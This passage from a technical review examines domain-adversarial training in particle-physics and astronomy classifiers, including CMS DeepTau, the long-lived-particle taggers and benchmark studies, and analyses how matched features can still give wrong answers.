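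The scores from version 2.1, the earlier classifier, disagreed with real data most at the top of the range. CMS physicists used to compensate afterwards by applying a correction factor to the number of candidates above a threshold. Such a factor adds uncertainty and leaves the shape of the score distribution wrong. For example, if the simulation predicts 1,000 candidates with scores above 0.9 and the data contain 900, a correction factor of 0.9 fixes the total, but the shape is still wrong if all 100 missing candidates should have scored above 0.99. CMS analyses also could not reliably feed the raw score into another classifier, because the error would carry over.

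### The control sample of Z decays

CMS used the same control sample for the adversary as for comparing scores. It consists of Z bosons that decay into two taus, one of which decays into a muon. The muon is easy to identify, and the detector can record the event based on the muon alone. The physicists required the muon and the tau candidate to have opposite charges, as two taus from a Z boson must. They also set an upper limit on a quantity calculated from the muon and the missing momentum, because this quantity tends to be large when the muon comes from a W boson.

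Each candidate also had to score above 0.9 against jets in DeepTau 2.1. With all these requirements, the purity estimated from simulation is 76%. The score requirement concentrates the adversary on the region where simulation and data disagreed most. However, the adversary receives no candidates below 0.9, so its training does not directly correct how the simulation describes them.

The simulated sample also included the backgrounds, so the adversary's two samples had roughly the same composition. Few simulated background events pass such a strict selection, so for some backgrounds the physicists loosened it and reweighted the events to the momentum distribution expected under the full selection. A modest error in the composition would do little harm. If the true purity were 70%, even a perfect tau identifier could separate real from simulated candidates with only 53% accuracy.

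### Training DeepTau with the adversary

CMS first trained DeepTau as an ordinary classifier on about 100 million simulated candidates, then continued training with the adversary attached. It multiplied the classification gradient by k₁ = 1 and the reversed domain gradient by k₂ = 10, which is equivalent to λ = 10 in a standard DANN.

In the highest bin of D_jet, where more than 96% of the candidates are genuine taus, adaptation reduced the difference between real and simulated counts from 17.4% to 0.9%. In most other bins, the counts agreed within their statistical uncertainties. Because CMS compared the same model before and after one stage of training, the adversary is by far the most likely cause of the improvement. But the 0.9% was measured on the 2018 events used to train the adversary, so a fresh sample would probably agree less well.

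Data from 2022 are a harder test because the collision energy had risen from 13 to 13.6 TeV, the average number of simultaneous collisions had risen from 37 to 46, and the detector performed differently. Among candidates with scores above 0.95, the adversary still improved the agreement appreciably in the last few bins, but some disagreement remained. The CMS physicists expect that retraining with 2022 data would bring the agreement close to the 2018 level. An adversary can only remove differences that exist between its two samples, so a change in the detector or the simulation can introduce artefacts that it was not trained to remove.

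CMS has continued to use version 2.5. In *Recent advancements in the tau reconstruction and identification techniques in CMS*, Cardini (2025) compared simulation with data from 2024 and the first half of 2025, using the combined mass of the muon and the tau candidate. Cardini judged that the simulation modelled DeepTau accurately even without a dedicated correction for taus. However, a mass distribution is a less direct test than the score itself, and the comparison did not include a version of DeepTau trained without the adversary.

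### Better jet rejection had other causes

Version 2.5 misidentifies 30–50% fewer jets as taus than version 2.1 at the same efficiency. CMS attributes the gain to a larger and more balanced training set, better-tuned settings and a revised choice of inputs. The adversary is unlikely to explain it, because the comparison used simulated events, where an adversary normally reduces accuracy somewhat.

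With strict thresholds, version 2.5 is slightly worse than version 2.1 at rejecting electrons and muons when the candidate's transverse momentum (the part at right angles to the beam) is above 100 GeV. CMS considers the adversary the likely cause. Training may have suppressed combinations of features that help to recognise electrons and muons but differ between data and simulation. This is an inference, because the two versions also differ in several other ways.

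### The correction factors that remained

CMS still calibrates version 2.5 against real data. The main correction factor is

SF = efficiency in real data / efficiency in simulation.

If 700 of 1,000 simulated taus pass a threshold and SF is 0.9, physicists count the 700 as 630.

To measure SF, the physicists go back to Z decays with one muon. They fit the combined mass of the muon and the tau candidate to separate genuine taus from background, and count the taus that pass the threshold. That count also depends on how many Z bosons the collisions produced and how efficiently CMS detects muons, so they compare it with the number of Z decays into two muons, which cancels part of the uncertainty.

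| What CMS measured | Correction factors for version 2.5 |
| --- | --- |
| Genuine taus from Z decays | Typically within 20% of 1, and mostly below it |
| Genuine taus above 100 GeV | Consistent with 1, with uncertainties of 8–16% |
| Electrons mistaken for taus, 2018, loose threshold | Consistent with 1, except for one type of decay in the central detector |
| Electrons mistaken for taus, 2022, loose threshold | Farther from 1 on average |
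| Muons mistaken for taus | Significantly different from 1 towards the ends of the detector |

The efficiency for real taus agreed with the simulation within 10% for 2018 and 15% for 2022. In both years, the factors from Z decays are closer to 1 than those for version 2.1. The improvement in 2022 is more persuasive, because the 2018 factors come from the same kind of event and the same year as the adversary's training data. Neither comparison separates the adversary's effect from the effects of the other changes in version 2.5.

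Above 100 GeV, where the physicists used taus from unusually heavy W bosons, the factors were equally good for both versions. The control sample did not target such energetic taus, so for them adversarial training may have weakened the rejection of electrons and muons without any visible benefit.

Corrections of up to 20% can be consistent with a disagreement of 0.9%, because the 0.9% describes a single bin among candidates that had already passed the control selection. If real taus fail that selection more often than simulated ones, the missing taus never reach the adversary, so it cannot detect the loss. CMS suggests several reasons why the correction factors fall below 1, including errors in simulating how quarks turn into hadrons and how precisely the detector's parts line up.

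### The CMS tagger for long-lived particles

Taus exist in large numbers, but *A deep neural network to search for new long-lived particles* describes a tagger, or jet classifier, for particles that nobody has observed. Some theories predict particles that would travel millimetres or metres before decaying, so their jets would start well away from the collision point. The main test case was the gluino, a hypothetical partner of the gluon.

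A gluino's jets look different depending on how far it travels before decaying. The network therefore receives an assumed decay length, cτ₀ (the mean lifetime multiplied by the speed of light), along with about 600 measurements of each jet. Physicists can set cτ₀ to any value from 10 micrometres to 10 metres and use the same network to search for particles with that decay length.

Ordinary jets have no such decay length, so CMS had to assign values to the jets it fed to the adversary. For both real and simulated jets, it used the cτ₀ values from the current batch of classification examples. The value therefore does not indicate whether a jet is real or simulated, and the encoder has to make the two indistinguishable to the adversary across the whole range of cτ₀.

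CMS used different real events for training, checking and estimating the remaining uncertainty:

| Real events | Purpose |
| --- | --- |
| One muon and large missing momentum | Training and tuning the adversary |
| Two muons with a combined transverse momentum above 100 GeV | Checking the agreement independently |
| Two muons with a combined transverse momentum below 100 GeV | Estimating the remaining uncertainty |

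Without adaptation, the real and simulated counts differed by up to 50% in some bins of the tagger's score. With adaptation, only small differences remained, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence fell by a factor of ten. This divergence is the square of the distance d_JS in the bound of Zhao and colleagues, so d_JS fell by a factor of about three.

The agreement also improved in the independent two-muon sample. This is good evidence that the encoder had not just learned the peculiarities of its training events, because the two samples contain different events produced by different processes. The one-muon events come about equally from W bosons and top quarks, while most of the two-muon events come from Z bosons and similar processes. However, both samples contain only ordinary jets.

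### From disagreement to uncertainty

To turn the remaining disagreement into an uncertainty, CMS measured the ratio ξ of real to simulated counts in each bin of the score. It then gave every simulated event two alternative weights,

w± = product over jets of [1 ± (ξ − 1)].

For an event with two jets in bins with ξ = 1.10 and ξ = 0.95, the weights are 1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045 and 0.90 × 1.05 = 0.945, so the event's contribution is uncertain by about 5%. A 50% disagreement in a bin would give weights of 1.5 and 0.5 for a single jet. After adaptation, the uncertainty in how often the tagger misclassifies ordinary jets as signal was typically below 10%.

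Adversarial training barely changes how sensitive a search would be. The CMS physicists expected only modest gains for heavy new particles, because most of the uncertainty comes from the limited numbers of real and simulated events. For example, in one category with at least three tagged jets, they expected 3.5 background events with an uncertainty of 2.5, mostly because the simulated samples were small. The adversary makes such a background prediction more trustworthy, but it cannot reduce the uncertainty that comes from having few events.

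### Apparent accuracy at long lifetimes

On simulated gluinos with cτ₀ up to 10 millimetres, the tagger performed about as well with the adversary as without it. At 1 metre, the version without the adversary looked better, but CMS concluded that this advantage came from patterns in the simulation that do not occur in real data. At such distances, the tagger depends more on the calorimeters, which measure energy, than on the tracks of charged particles near the collision point.

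CMS's explanation is plausible, and the constructed example with features A and B behaves the same way. But both performance curves come from simulated signal. The adversary could also have removed some useful information about long-lived particles, which would lower the curve just as much. Measuring how much of the difference was false would require real jets from such particles.

For the same reason, CMS could not measure a correction factor for the signal as it did for taus. It proposed to let the search itself determine the factor. Suppose that every signal event contains two displaced jets and that the tagger recognises each with probability ε. The ratio of events with two tags to events with one is

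ε² / [2ε(1 − ε)] = ε / [2(1 − ε)],

which does not depend on how many signal events there are. It is 0.75 for ε = 0.60 but only 0.46 for ε = 0.48, so the observed ratio would reveal an efficiency 20% lower than expected.

In practice the constraint is loose. CMS tested it on simulated stand-in data containing a signal just strong enough for the search to exclude. At 68% confidence, the fit only constrained the correction factor to be above 0.6 for one version of the gluino model and above 0.3 for another. The true efficiency could therefore be far below the simulated one without contradicting the fit. If the data contain no signal, the fit cannot constrain the factor at all.

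### Reusing the tagger to search for heavy neutral leptons

The CMS Collaboration (2024), in *Search for long-lived heavy neutral leptons*, extended the tagger and applied it to real data from 2016 to 2018. Heavy neutral leptons are hypothetical heavy relatives of neutrinos. The search covered masses between 2 and 20 GeV and targeted decays into a jet and a charged lepton. The lepton can end up inside the jet, so the new tagger has separate classes for displaced jets that contain an electron, a muon or a tau.

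CMS also changed the adversary's loss to one that approximates the Wasserstein (earth mover's) distance. Unlike cross-entropy, whose reversed gradient can almost vanish, the new loss has well-defined gradients, which the physicists say makes training more stable. They trained the adversary on events, mostly from Z bosons, in which the two leptons had a combined mass above 80 GeV, and searched for the signal below that mass.

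The adapted scores agreed well with the data in both regions, apart from a slight excess of simulated events that contain only jets from quarks and gluons. CMS nevertheless took its final background prediction from real events in neighbouring regions. Errors in the simulated background therefore hardly affect the result, but the signal prediction still depends on simulation.

To estimate how wrong that might be, the physicists used a sample rich in top quarks, which contains real particles that travel a short way before decaying. They compared how efficiently CMS reconstructs the displaced tracks in data and simulation, then varied the efficiency for the three most displaced tracks in each signal jet. The resulting uncertainty in the tagging efficiency was below 10% for tracks that passed within a millimetre of the collision point and 10–20% for more displaced ones. The search found no excess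 over the expected background, and CMS set limits on how strongly heavy neutral leptons can interact.

### The ATLAS search for displaced jets

*Search for neutral long-lived particles in pp collisions* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2022) looked for uncharged particles that decay inside the calorimeters. These decays would produce narrow jets that have no tracks leading to them and deposit an unusually large share of their energy in the outer part of the calorimeter. It was the first ATLAS analysis to use an adversary to counter errors in the simulated inputs.

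The network sorts jets into three classes: jets from long-lived particles, ordinary jets, and a background caused by muons that travel alongside the beam and radiate energy into the calorimeter. ATLAS trained it on about a million jets of each class, using simulation for the first two classes and real data for the beam background.

Class and domain therefore partly coincided, as they did in LHCb's competition. A network that had learned to distinguish real data from simulation could use that distinction to identify beam background, and would then give real ordinary jets higher beam-background scores than simulated ones. ATLAS cites the mixture of real and simulated training data as a reason for adding the adversary.

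The adversary received the network's three output scores, as in the method Louppe and colleagues developed for nuisance parameters. It was trained on a separate sample of real and simulated events in which two ordinary jets fly apart with nearly balanced momenta. Since both the real and simulated events contained ordinary jets, the adversary could not tell them apart by using the difference between beam background and ordinary jets.

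ATLAS chose λ = 10 because this value reduced the effect of simulation errors while still separating the classes well. With the adversary, the scores of real and simulated two-jet events agreed much better. However, the more energetic jet in these events needed a transverse momentum above 400 GeV, while the search accepts jets from 70 or 80 GeV. The evidence for agreement at lower energies therefore comes partly from the less energetic jet of each pair, which needed only 60 GeV.

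ATLAS converted the remaining disagreement into an uncertainty on the signal efficiency as follows:

1. For each badly modelled input, measure the difference between real and simulated two-jet events.
2. Shift that input in every simulated signal event by a random amount, with a typical size set by the measured difference, and run the classifiers again.
3. Repeat this many times and see how much the fraction of accepted signal events varies.

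The uncertainty reached 6% for some signal models, similar to the uncertainties from the trigger and from the jets' energies. The procedure assumes that the simulation makes similar errors for displaced jets and for the ordinary jets in the two-jet sample.

The background prediction did not depend on simulation. ATLAS used two nearly independent variables to divide the real events into four regions: A, where both variables look like signal; B and C, where only one does; and D, where neither does. For independent variables, the expected background in A is

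N_A = N_B · N_C / N_D.

In the selection for heavier particles, this gave an expected background of 7 × 233 / 131, or about 12 events, with an uncertainty of about 5, and ATLAS observed 22. In the selection for lighter particles, it expected about 11 and observed 23. Background alone would produce excesses at least this large about 8% of the time in each selection, so ATLAS treated the results as consistent with background and set limits.

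ATLAS physicists later reused the tagger, including its adversarial training, in *Search for neutral long-lived particles that decay into displaced jets* (2024). They looked for a displaced jet together with either two other jets, a W boson or a Z boson. They again compared the inputs in two-jet events and kept a dedicated uncertainty for errors the adversary had not removed.

### How far the checks reach

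| | DeepTau 2.5 | CMS long-lived-particle tagger | ATLAS displaced-jet tagger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input to the adversary | Internal features | Internal features | Three output scores |
| Real events for the adversary | Z decays into taus | Ordinary jets with one muon | Ordinary jets in pairs |
| Agreement checked on | The same sample, then 2022 data | The same sample, then two-muon events | Two-jet events |
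| Kept afterwards | Correction factors from real taus | Uncertainty on mistaken jets and a correction to signal efficiency | Uncertainty of up to 6% on signal efficiency |

DeepTau has the strongest evidence, because physicists can measure its efficiency on real taus. But those taus come from known particles, so a search for a new heavy particle that decays into taus has to assume that the same correction factors apply to the new particle's taus. Above 100 GeV, the factors are uncertain by 8–16%.

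In the agreement checks for the long-lived-particle taggers, all the real jets are ordinary ones. Good agreement means that the simulation correctly predicts how often ordinary jets resemble the signal, but it is much weaker evidence about how often the tagger would recognise a real displaced jet. Yet the heavy neutral lepton search and the ATLAS search both estimate their background from data, so they rely on the simulated tagger response mainly for that recognition rate.

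The displaced tracks in the heavy neutral lepton search come closest to filling this gap. They are from real data and are displaced like the signal's tracks, although they test only part of what the tagger uses. CMS derived an uncertainty of 10–20% from them at larger displacements, while ATLAS derived 6% from ordinary jets. The detectors and signals are too different for a direct comparison, but a physicist who can test only on ordinary jets should allow for the possibility that the simulation describes displaced jets less well.

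## What it gains and what it costs in accuracy

An adversary is meant to raise a classifier's accuracy on real data, but it often lowers accuracy on simulation. Measuring both changes requires labels in both domains, which the CMS and ATLAS physicists did not have for long-lived particles. Of the studies below, some used real images that people had already labelled, several used a second simulation in place of real data, and one estimated the share of signal from a peak in a mass distribution.

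### Synthetic digits and traffic signs

Ganin and Lempitsky made the first synthetic-to-real measurements with a DANN. For one task, they generated about 500,000 images of numbers from Windows fonts and tested on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. They chose by hand how much to vary the position, colours and blur to make the images resemble the photographs. For the other task, they trained on 100,000 synthetic images of 43 kinds of traffic sign and tested on photographs of German signs.

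Ganin and colleagues repeated both experiments for the journal paper. Gallego, Calvo-Zaragoza and Fisher ran them again with their own code for *Incremental Unsupervised Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2020). The last column of the table is the DANN's gain divided by the gain from training on labelled real images.

| Task and version | No adaptation | DANN | Trained on real labels | Share of gap closed |
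| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits, conference paper | 86.7% | 90.5% | 92.4% | 66% |
| Digits, journal paper | 86.7% | 91.1% | 92.2% | 80% |
| Digits, rerun | 85.2% | 87.2% | 90.9% | 36% |
| Signs, conference paper | 74.0% | 88.7% | 99.9% | 57% |
| Signs, journal paper | 79.0% | 88.7% | 99.8% | 46% |
| Signs, rerun | 69.8% | 85.3% | 97.9% | 55% |

The DANN improved accuracy every time, but the share of the gap it closed is an unstable measure. For traffic signs, the DANN was equally accurate in the conference and journal papers, and the share fell in the journal paper only because the unadapted network had improved. For digits, the gap is less than six points, so a two-point difference in the DANN's accuracy changes the share by more than 33 percentage points.

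Both original papers raised λ to 1 on a fixed schedule, without using real labels to set it. Neither reports accuracy on synthetic test images, so their results show the gain in accuracy on real images but not any loss on synthetic ones.

The gain can also be close to zero. Ganin and colleagues tried to adapt a classifier from handwritten digits to house numbers, which look very different, and could not improve on the unadapted accuracy of about 25%. They also classified product reviews as positive or negative, training on reviews of one kind of product and testing on another. Each of the 12 tasks had 2,000 labelled and 2,000 unlabelled reviews for training, and they chose λ without target labels. Average accuracy was 76.3% with the adversary and 76.1% without. People wrote these reviews, so the result is weak evidence of how much the adversary would help text classifiers trained on computer-generated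 examples, where the differences between domains could be much larger.

### MINERvA: a simulation with altered physics

Perdue and colleagues used a DANN to work out which of 11 segments of the MINERvA detector a neutrino had hit. They trained it on one simulation and tested it on another with deliberately altered physics, using 1.2 million events from each. They tried three alterations:

- **Neutrino energies.** Changing the energy spectrum of the beam made little difference to an unadapted network. Both simulations contained the same kinds of events in different proportions.
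- **Type of collision.** They trained on collisions that produce few particles and tested on collisions that often produce large cascades. Surprisingly, this also did little harm.
- **Scattering inside the nucleus.** Particles from a collision can scatter again before they leave the nucleus. A network trained on a simulation without this effect was clearly less accurate on events that included it.

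In the last case, the DANN recovered all of the lost accuracy. It also did better than an ordinary network trained on labelled events from the correct simulation, although the difference shrank as training continued. Perdue and colleagues suspected that the DANN had benefited from training on twice as many events, so they trained it on fewer. With 600,000 labelled and 600,000 unlabelled events, it did slightly worse than the network trained on the correct simulation. With all 1.2 million labelled events and 600,000 unlabelled ones, it did better again.

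Part of a DANN's gain can come from having more data rather than from removing artefacts. This may also explain why Perdue and colleagues saw an improvement in the source domain, where one would normally expect an adversary to reduce accuracy. They presented their results as curves without giving final accuracies, so the size of either effect is hard to judge.

### A Higgs classifier and two background simulations

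*Adversarial domain adaptation to reduce sample bias* (Clavijo, Glaysher and colleagues, 2020) gives the clearest measurement of gain and cost together. The task was to recognise Higgs bosons produced with top quarks, as in the report by Fatkhullin, who contributed to an early stage of the analysis. The source and target domains came from two simulators whose simulated backgrounds differ. Each domain had 546,000 signal events and as many background events, half of them kept for testing. For training, the team reduced the signal in the target domain to the 5% expected in real data and weighted the adversary's source events to match.

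The study compared the usual cross-entropy domain loss with a linear one, which pushes the adversary's raw output up for source events and down for target events. Each AUC in the table is an average over about 200 training runs.

| Training | AUC on source | AUC on target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No adversary | 0.776 | 0.657 |
| Cross-entropy domain loss, λ = 20 | 0.757 | 0.756 |
| Linear domain loss, λ = 0.00001 | 0.760 | 0.760 |

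With the linear loss, the classifier lost 0.016 on the source and gained 0.103 on the target. Purity, the fraction of selected events that are signal, changed similarly. At a threshold that keeps half of the signal, it fell from 14.8% to 13.7% on the source and rose from about 8% to almost exactly 13.7% on the target.

Clavijo and colleagues chose λ without target labels. From the values that gave the smallest Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between source and target scores, they took the one with the highest source AUC. However, they had already used the target AUC to choose the network sizes, in three searches of about 1,000 trials each. Someone working with real data could not do that and might get a somewhat worse result.

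The experiment was also easier than a real application because the signal came from the same simulation in both domains. It therefore shows that an adversary can correct for a badly simulated background, but it didn't test a badly simulated signal. The two domains also had matching signal fractions, which helped. When the fractions differed by a factor of two, the AUC was biased by 1.4%. That is small compared with the gain, but the mismatch in a real search could be much larger.

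### Lambda hyperons at CLAS12

An adversary can make simulated data agree better with real data without improving the classifier's performance on real data. McEneaney and Vossen (2023), in *Domain-Adversarial Graph Neural Networks for Λ Hyperon Identification with CLAS12*, trained networks to find Λ hyperons, short-lived particles that decay into a proton and a pion. They used about 140,000 simulated events and a similar number of real ones from CLAS12, a detector at Jefferson Lab in the United States that records collisions between electrons and protons.

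Individual real events have no labels, but the proton and pion from a Λ decay have an invariant mass close to 1.116 GeV. The Λ events therefore form a peak above a smooth background in the mass distribution, and fitting the peak and background gives the purity of the selected sample.

| Selection | Purity on real data | Distance D between real and simulated scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No network | 19.5% | – |
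| Ordinary network | 38.2% | 0.262 |
| Network with adversary | 35.4% | 0.217 |

McEneaney and Vossen suggest that the features common to both domains may be less useful for recognising a Λ. Two training choices could also have contributed. Half of the simulated events contained a Λ, compared with less than a fifth of the real ones even near the peak, so the adversary could use the class proportions to tell the domains apart. They also chose λ and the other settings by searching for the highest AUC on simulated events, which favours networks that still rely on simulation artefacts, as the constructed example with features A and B shows. The distance D fell only slightly, which suggests that adaptation was far from complete.

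The 2.8-point difference in purity is an imprecise measure of the accuracy lost, because McEneaney and Vossen used a different score threshold for each network. A stricter threshold usually raises purity but discards more of the signal, and the fits do not show what fraction of the real Λ hyperons each network kept.

### Simulated and real galaxies

Astronomers can sometimes test a classifier on real images that volunteers have labelled. Brauer, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *From Simulations to Surveys*, trained a network to classify galaxies as elliptical, spiral or irregular. The source was 3,232 galaxies from a cosmological simulation, which they flipped and rotated to make 25,856 images. The target was 6,416 real images from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey. Accuracy on the real images was 46.8% without adaptation and 86.5% with a DANN at λ = 0.1, a value they picked from a small grid.

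A gain of 40 points is exceptional, and some of it probably reflects a poor baseline, since training without adaptation was unstable and stopped early. Accuracy also overstates performance here because most of the real galaxies are spirals. A related method in the same study reached 87.3% accuracy, but its F1 score averaged over the three classes was only 0.63. F1 combines precision, the fraction of examples assigned to a class that belong to it, with recall, the fraction of examples in the class that are found. Brauer and colleagues say that classification of the rare irregular galaxies still needs work.

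Adaptation doesn't always help in astronomy: in the *Euclid* search, matching the features did not reduce false positives.

### Transients for the Roman telescope

For a rare class, the apparent benefit of adversarial training can depend on the classification threshold. NASA's Roman Space Telescope is designed to find supernovae and other transients by subtracting an earlier image of the same patch of sky from a new one. Most of the spots that remain are subtraction errors. Before any real Roman images existed, Gandhi, Mahabal and colleagues trained a classifier to reject these errors (*Identifying Gems from Roman RAPIDly*, 2026).

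The source domain was simulated images from OpenUniverse2024 with extra transients inserted. The transients already in the simulation stood in for real data. They leave different errors after image subtraction than the inserted ones do. The table gives results at a score threshold of 0.5 and at the thresholds that maximise F1.

| Dataset and measure | No adaptation, threshold 0.5 | DANN, threshold 0.5 | No adaptation, best F1 | DANN, best F1 |
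| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inserted transients (source), precision | 91% | 84% | 91% | 89% |
| Inserted transients (source), recall | 56% | 59% | 56% | 60% |
| OpenUniverse2024 (target), precision | 35% | 27% | 36% | 49% |
| OpenUniverse2024 (target), recall | 54% | 85% | 54% | 72% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the DANN found more of the target transients than the unadapted network, but a smaller fraction of its detections were real. The unadapted network found about 96 of the 177 transients in the target test set, with around 180 false alarms. The DANN found about 150, with around 410 false alarms. The F1 score on the target was nearly the same, at 0.42 without adaptation and 0.41 with it.

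At the best thresholds, the DANN found about 127 transients in the target data with about 130 false alarms, compared with 96 and 170 for the unadapted network, and F1 rose from 0.43 to 0.58. But finding the best threshold requires target labels, which would not exist in the first months of a mission. An astronomer who kept the default threshold of 0.5 would get the extra transients, but also more than twice as many false alarms.

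The effect on source accuracy is less clear. At a threshold of 0.5, precision fell by seven points and recall rose by three, leaving F1 at 0.69. The DANN's source figures at the best threshold look inconsistent with those at 0.5, because moving a threshold cannot raise precision by five points and recall by one on the same test set. The comparison was also slightly unfair to the DANN, which had 100,000 labelled examples and 100,000 unlabelled target examples, while the unadapted network had 200,000 labelled examples.

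### Where the lost accuracy comes from

Some of the accuracy a classifier loses on simulation was never available on real data. In the constructed example, discarding the artefact B lowers accuracy by ten points on simulation and raises it by 35 on real data. The ten-point loss is only apparent, because those points came from a feature that is always off in real data. CMS physicists gave the same explanation for their long-lived-particle tagger, which seemed to get worse at long lifetimes when they added the adversary.

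Adversarial training lowers accuracy on real data if it discards a feature that was badly simulated but would have worked on real data. In the constructed example, suppose instead that B is on for 80% of class 1 and never for class 0 in real data. The simulation is still wrong about B, but a classifier that follows B is now right 90% of the time on real data, compared with 85% for one that follows A.

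| Behaviour of B in real data | Effect of discarding B on simulated accuracy | Effect on real accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always off | −10 points | +35 points |
| On for 80% of class 1 and never for class 0 | −10 points | −5 points |

The simulated accuracy is the same in both cases, so it cannot be used to tell whether the loss is apparent or real. But the adversary puts less pressure on this version of B, because it carries much less information about the domain. It is on in 50% of simulated examples and 40% of real ones. By the same calculation as before, the encoder does best by passing on only A when λ is above about 44, compared with 1.1 in the original example. A moderate λ would therefore remove the pure artefact and keep the useful but imperfect feature. The risk of losing real accuracy is greatest for features that are both very useful and very badly simulated, and when λ is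 much higher than it needs to be.

Different class proportions also cause a real loss, because the encoder then has a reason to hide the class itself.

Unstable training can reduce accuracy in both domains at once. In 3,000 training runs, Clavijo and colleagues saw large spikes in the losses in about 0.7% of runs with the cross-entropy domain loss and 1.6% of those with the linear one. The spikes were more common at higher λ. Going back to the weights from ten epochs earlier made them disappear. The researchers also saw severe oscillations with the Adam optimiser, and stopped them by switching to RMSProp, a similar method without momentum.

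Gallego and colleagues saw much more frequent failures. They tested an extension of the DANN that adds its own most confident predictions to the training labels. With batches of 32 traffic signs, average accuracy on the target was 94.5% at λ = 0.01 but 24.0% at λ = 0.1. With batches of 256, the larger λ gave slightly higher accuracy. When training collapsed, accuracy on the labelled source data also fell to about the level of guessing, so this kind of failure is easy to detect without target labels.

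### Reporting the cost

A fair report gives accuracy on both simulated and real data, with and without the adversary. In the constructed example, accuracy falls from 95% to 85% on simulated data but rises from 50% to 85% on real data, so reporting only the ten-point loss would be misleading. The unadapted network should have the same architecture, the same labelled examples and as much tuning as the adapted one. A simple way to do this is to set λ to zero and leave everything else unchanged, provided the unadapted network also trains to completion.

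A classifier trained on labelled target data is a useful comparison. Clavijo and colleagues did not report one, so it is unclear whether the 0.016 of AUC that their classifier lost on the source could have been kept on the target. If a classifier trained on the target had reached an AUC of only 0.760, adversarial training would almost certainly have removed nothing useful for the target. If it had reached 0.80, adversarial training might have removed some useful information, although incomplete adaptation could also explain the difference.

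The report should say where target labels influenced the result, including the choice of λ, network size, stopping point and threshold. For a rare class, showing precision at every level of recall is better than picking one threshold, but networks should at least be compared at the same recall. Results should also cover several random seeds and count failed runs.

If the target data has no labels, the drop in accuracy on simulation is still worth reporting, but only as a change in simulated accuracy, since it doesn't measure the accuracy lost through adaptation on real data. An independent measurement on real data is more informative, even if it covers only part of the problem. At CLAS12, the mass fit was enough to show that the sample had not become purer, even though the real and simulated scores agreed better.

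## When matched features still give wrong answers

If simulated and real data contain the same share of each class, matching their features no longer forces a classifier to make mistakes. But the matching can still pair the wrong classes, for example by giving real apples the features of simulated pears.

### A perfect match with the classes swapped

Zhao and colleagues constructed a simple example of this failure, in which each input is a single number x:

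- **Simulated inputs** lie evenly between −1 and 0. Those above −1/2 belong to class 1 and the rest to class 0.
- **Real inputs** lie evenly between 1 and 2. Those below 3/2 belong to class 1 and the rest to class 0.

Each domain has equal numbers of the two classes. A single rule also classifies every input correctly in both domains: choose class 1 if x is between −1/2 and 3/2.

Now suppose the encoder adds 1 to every simulated input and subtracts 1 from every real one. (A single function can do this, because the two ranges don't overlap.) Both sets of features then lie evenly between 0 and 1, and no adversary can do better than chance. But class 1 fills the upper half of the simulated range and the lower half of the real one. Whichever class the label predictor assigns to a feature value, it is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so

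ε_sim + ε_real = 1.

Training on simulated labels lowers ε_sim to 0, which raises ε_real to 1. An unadapted classifier with its threshold at −1/2 would have put every real input in class 1 and been right half the time, so in this case adaptation reduces accuracy on real data from 50% to 0%.

An encoder that maps each real input x to 2 − x instead of x − 1 would have classified every real input correctly. The real features would fill the same range in the opposite order, so class 1 would land in the upper half in both domains. The two encoders have the same class loss and the same domain loss, so the DANN objective does not favor the correct one. The lower bound for unequal class proportions is zero here, and in the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, the failure appears only in the joint error J.

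### An artefact that the adversary cannot detect

In the constructed example with features A and B, the artefact B revealed the domain because it was always off in real data. Suppose instead that B is on for half of the real examples in each class. This could happen if a detector channel carried a clear signal in the simulation but only noise in the real data.

B is also on for half of the simulated examples, so the distribution of B alone is the same in both domains. An adversary that receives only B therefore performs at chance. The scores of a classifier that follows B also match across domains, with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of 0, compared with 0.5 in the original example. But the classifier is still 95% accurate on simulated data and 50% accurate on real data.

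An adversary that receives both features can learn that A and B agree in 81.5% of simulated examples but in only half of the real ones. If it classifies an example as simulated when they agree and as real otherwise, it is right about 66% of the time. The encoder can hide this difference by dropping either feature, and it does better to drop A, which is less useful on simulated data.

| Features passed on | L_domain, original example | L_domain, new example | L_class − 2 · L_domain, original | L_class − 2 · L_domain, new |
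| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 0.440 | 0.636 | −0.739 | −1.131 |
| B only | 0.477 | 0.693 | −0.756 | **−1.188** |
| A only | 0.693 | 0.693 | **−0.964** | −0.964 |
| Neither | 0.693 | 0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 |

At λ = 2, the encoder discards the artefact in the original example and the genuine feature in the new one. When λ is below about 1, it passes on both features in the new example, but the classifier still relies on B whenever the two conflict. Accuracy on real data is therefore 50% at every useful value of λ.

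Matched features can still predict the class only in the source domain. A researcher who saw a domain classifier score 66% on the inputs and 50% on the adapted features could miss this and reasonably conclude that adaptation had worked. Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026) write in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* that matching methods struggle in two common situations, when features predict the class only in the source domain and when unlabelled target data is scarce.

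### Missing overlap and lost information

More unlabelled data would not show which match is correct. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) demonstrates this with points in a square. The simulated points fill the upper-left and lower-right quarters, and the real points fill the lower-left and upper-right quarters. In both domains, points in the upper half belong to class 1. The encoder can output either a point's height or its horizontal position, but not both.

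Height gives the right class on both simulated and real data. Horizontal position is also always right on simulated data, where every point on the left is in class 1, but it is always wrong on real data, where every point on the left is in class 0. Each coordinate has the same distribution in both domains, so adversarial training doesn't push the encoder to keep height rather than horizontal position.

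The problem arises because the simulation contains no points in the quarters where the real ones lie. If it covered every kind of real input, a researcher could weight the simulated examples to match the real ones and would not need to hide anything. Johansson and colleagues turned this into a bound:

ε_real ≤ weighted simulated error + missing overlap + η.

The weighted error counts each simulated example in proportion to how common its features are in real data, wherever the simulation has enough examples. The missing overlap measures how much of the real data falls where the simulation has few examples. The last term, η, measures how much more the encoder's discarded information matters for real examples than for simulated ones. Researchers can estimate the weighted error and the missing overlap without real labels, but not η. In the example with swapped classes, the first two terms are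 0 and η is 1.

An encoder that discards nothing has η = 0, but it can't improve the overlap. Johansson and colleagues suspect that η grows as the encoder discards more, which would justify adding a decoder that rebuilds the input, as in the soil-radar study. A more varied simulation is usually a better way to improve the overlap, because it doesn't require discarding information. The bound also assumes that identical inputs have the same class probabilities in both domains. Artefact B violates this assumption, because an example with B on is likely to be in class 1 only if it is simulated.

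### What a successful training run guarantees

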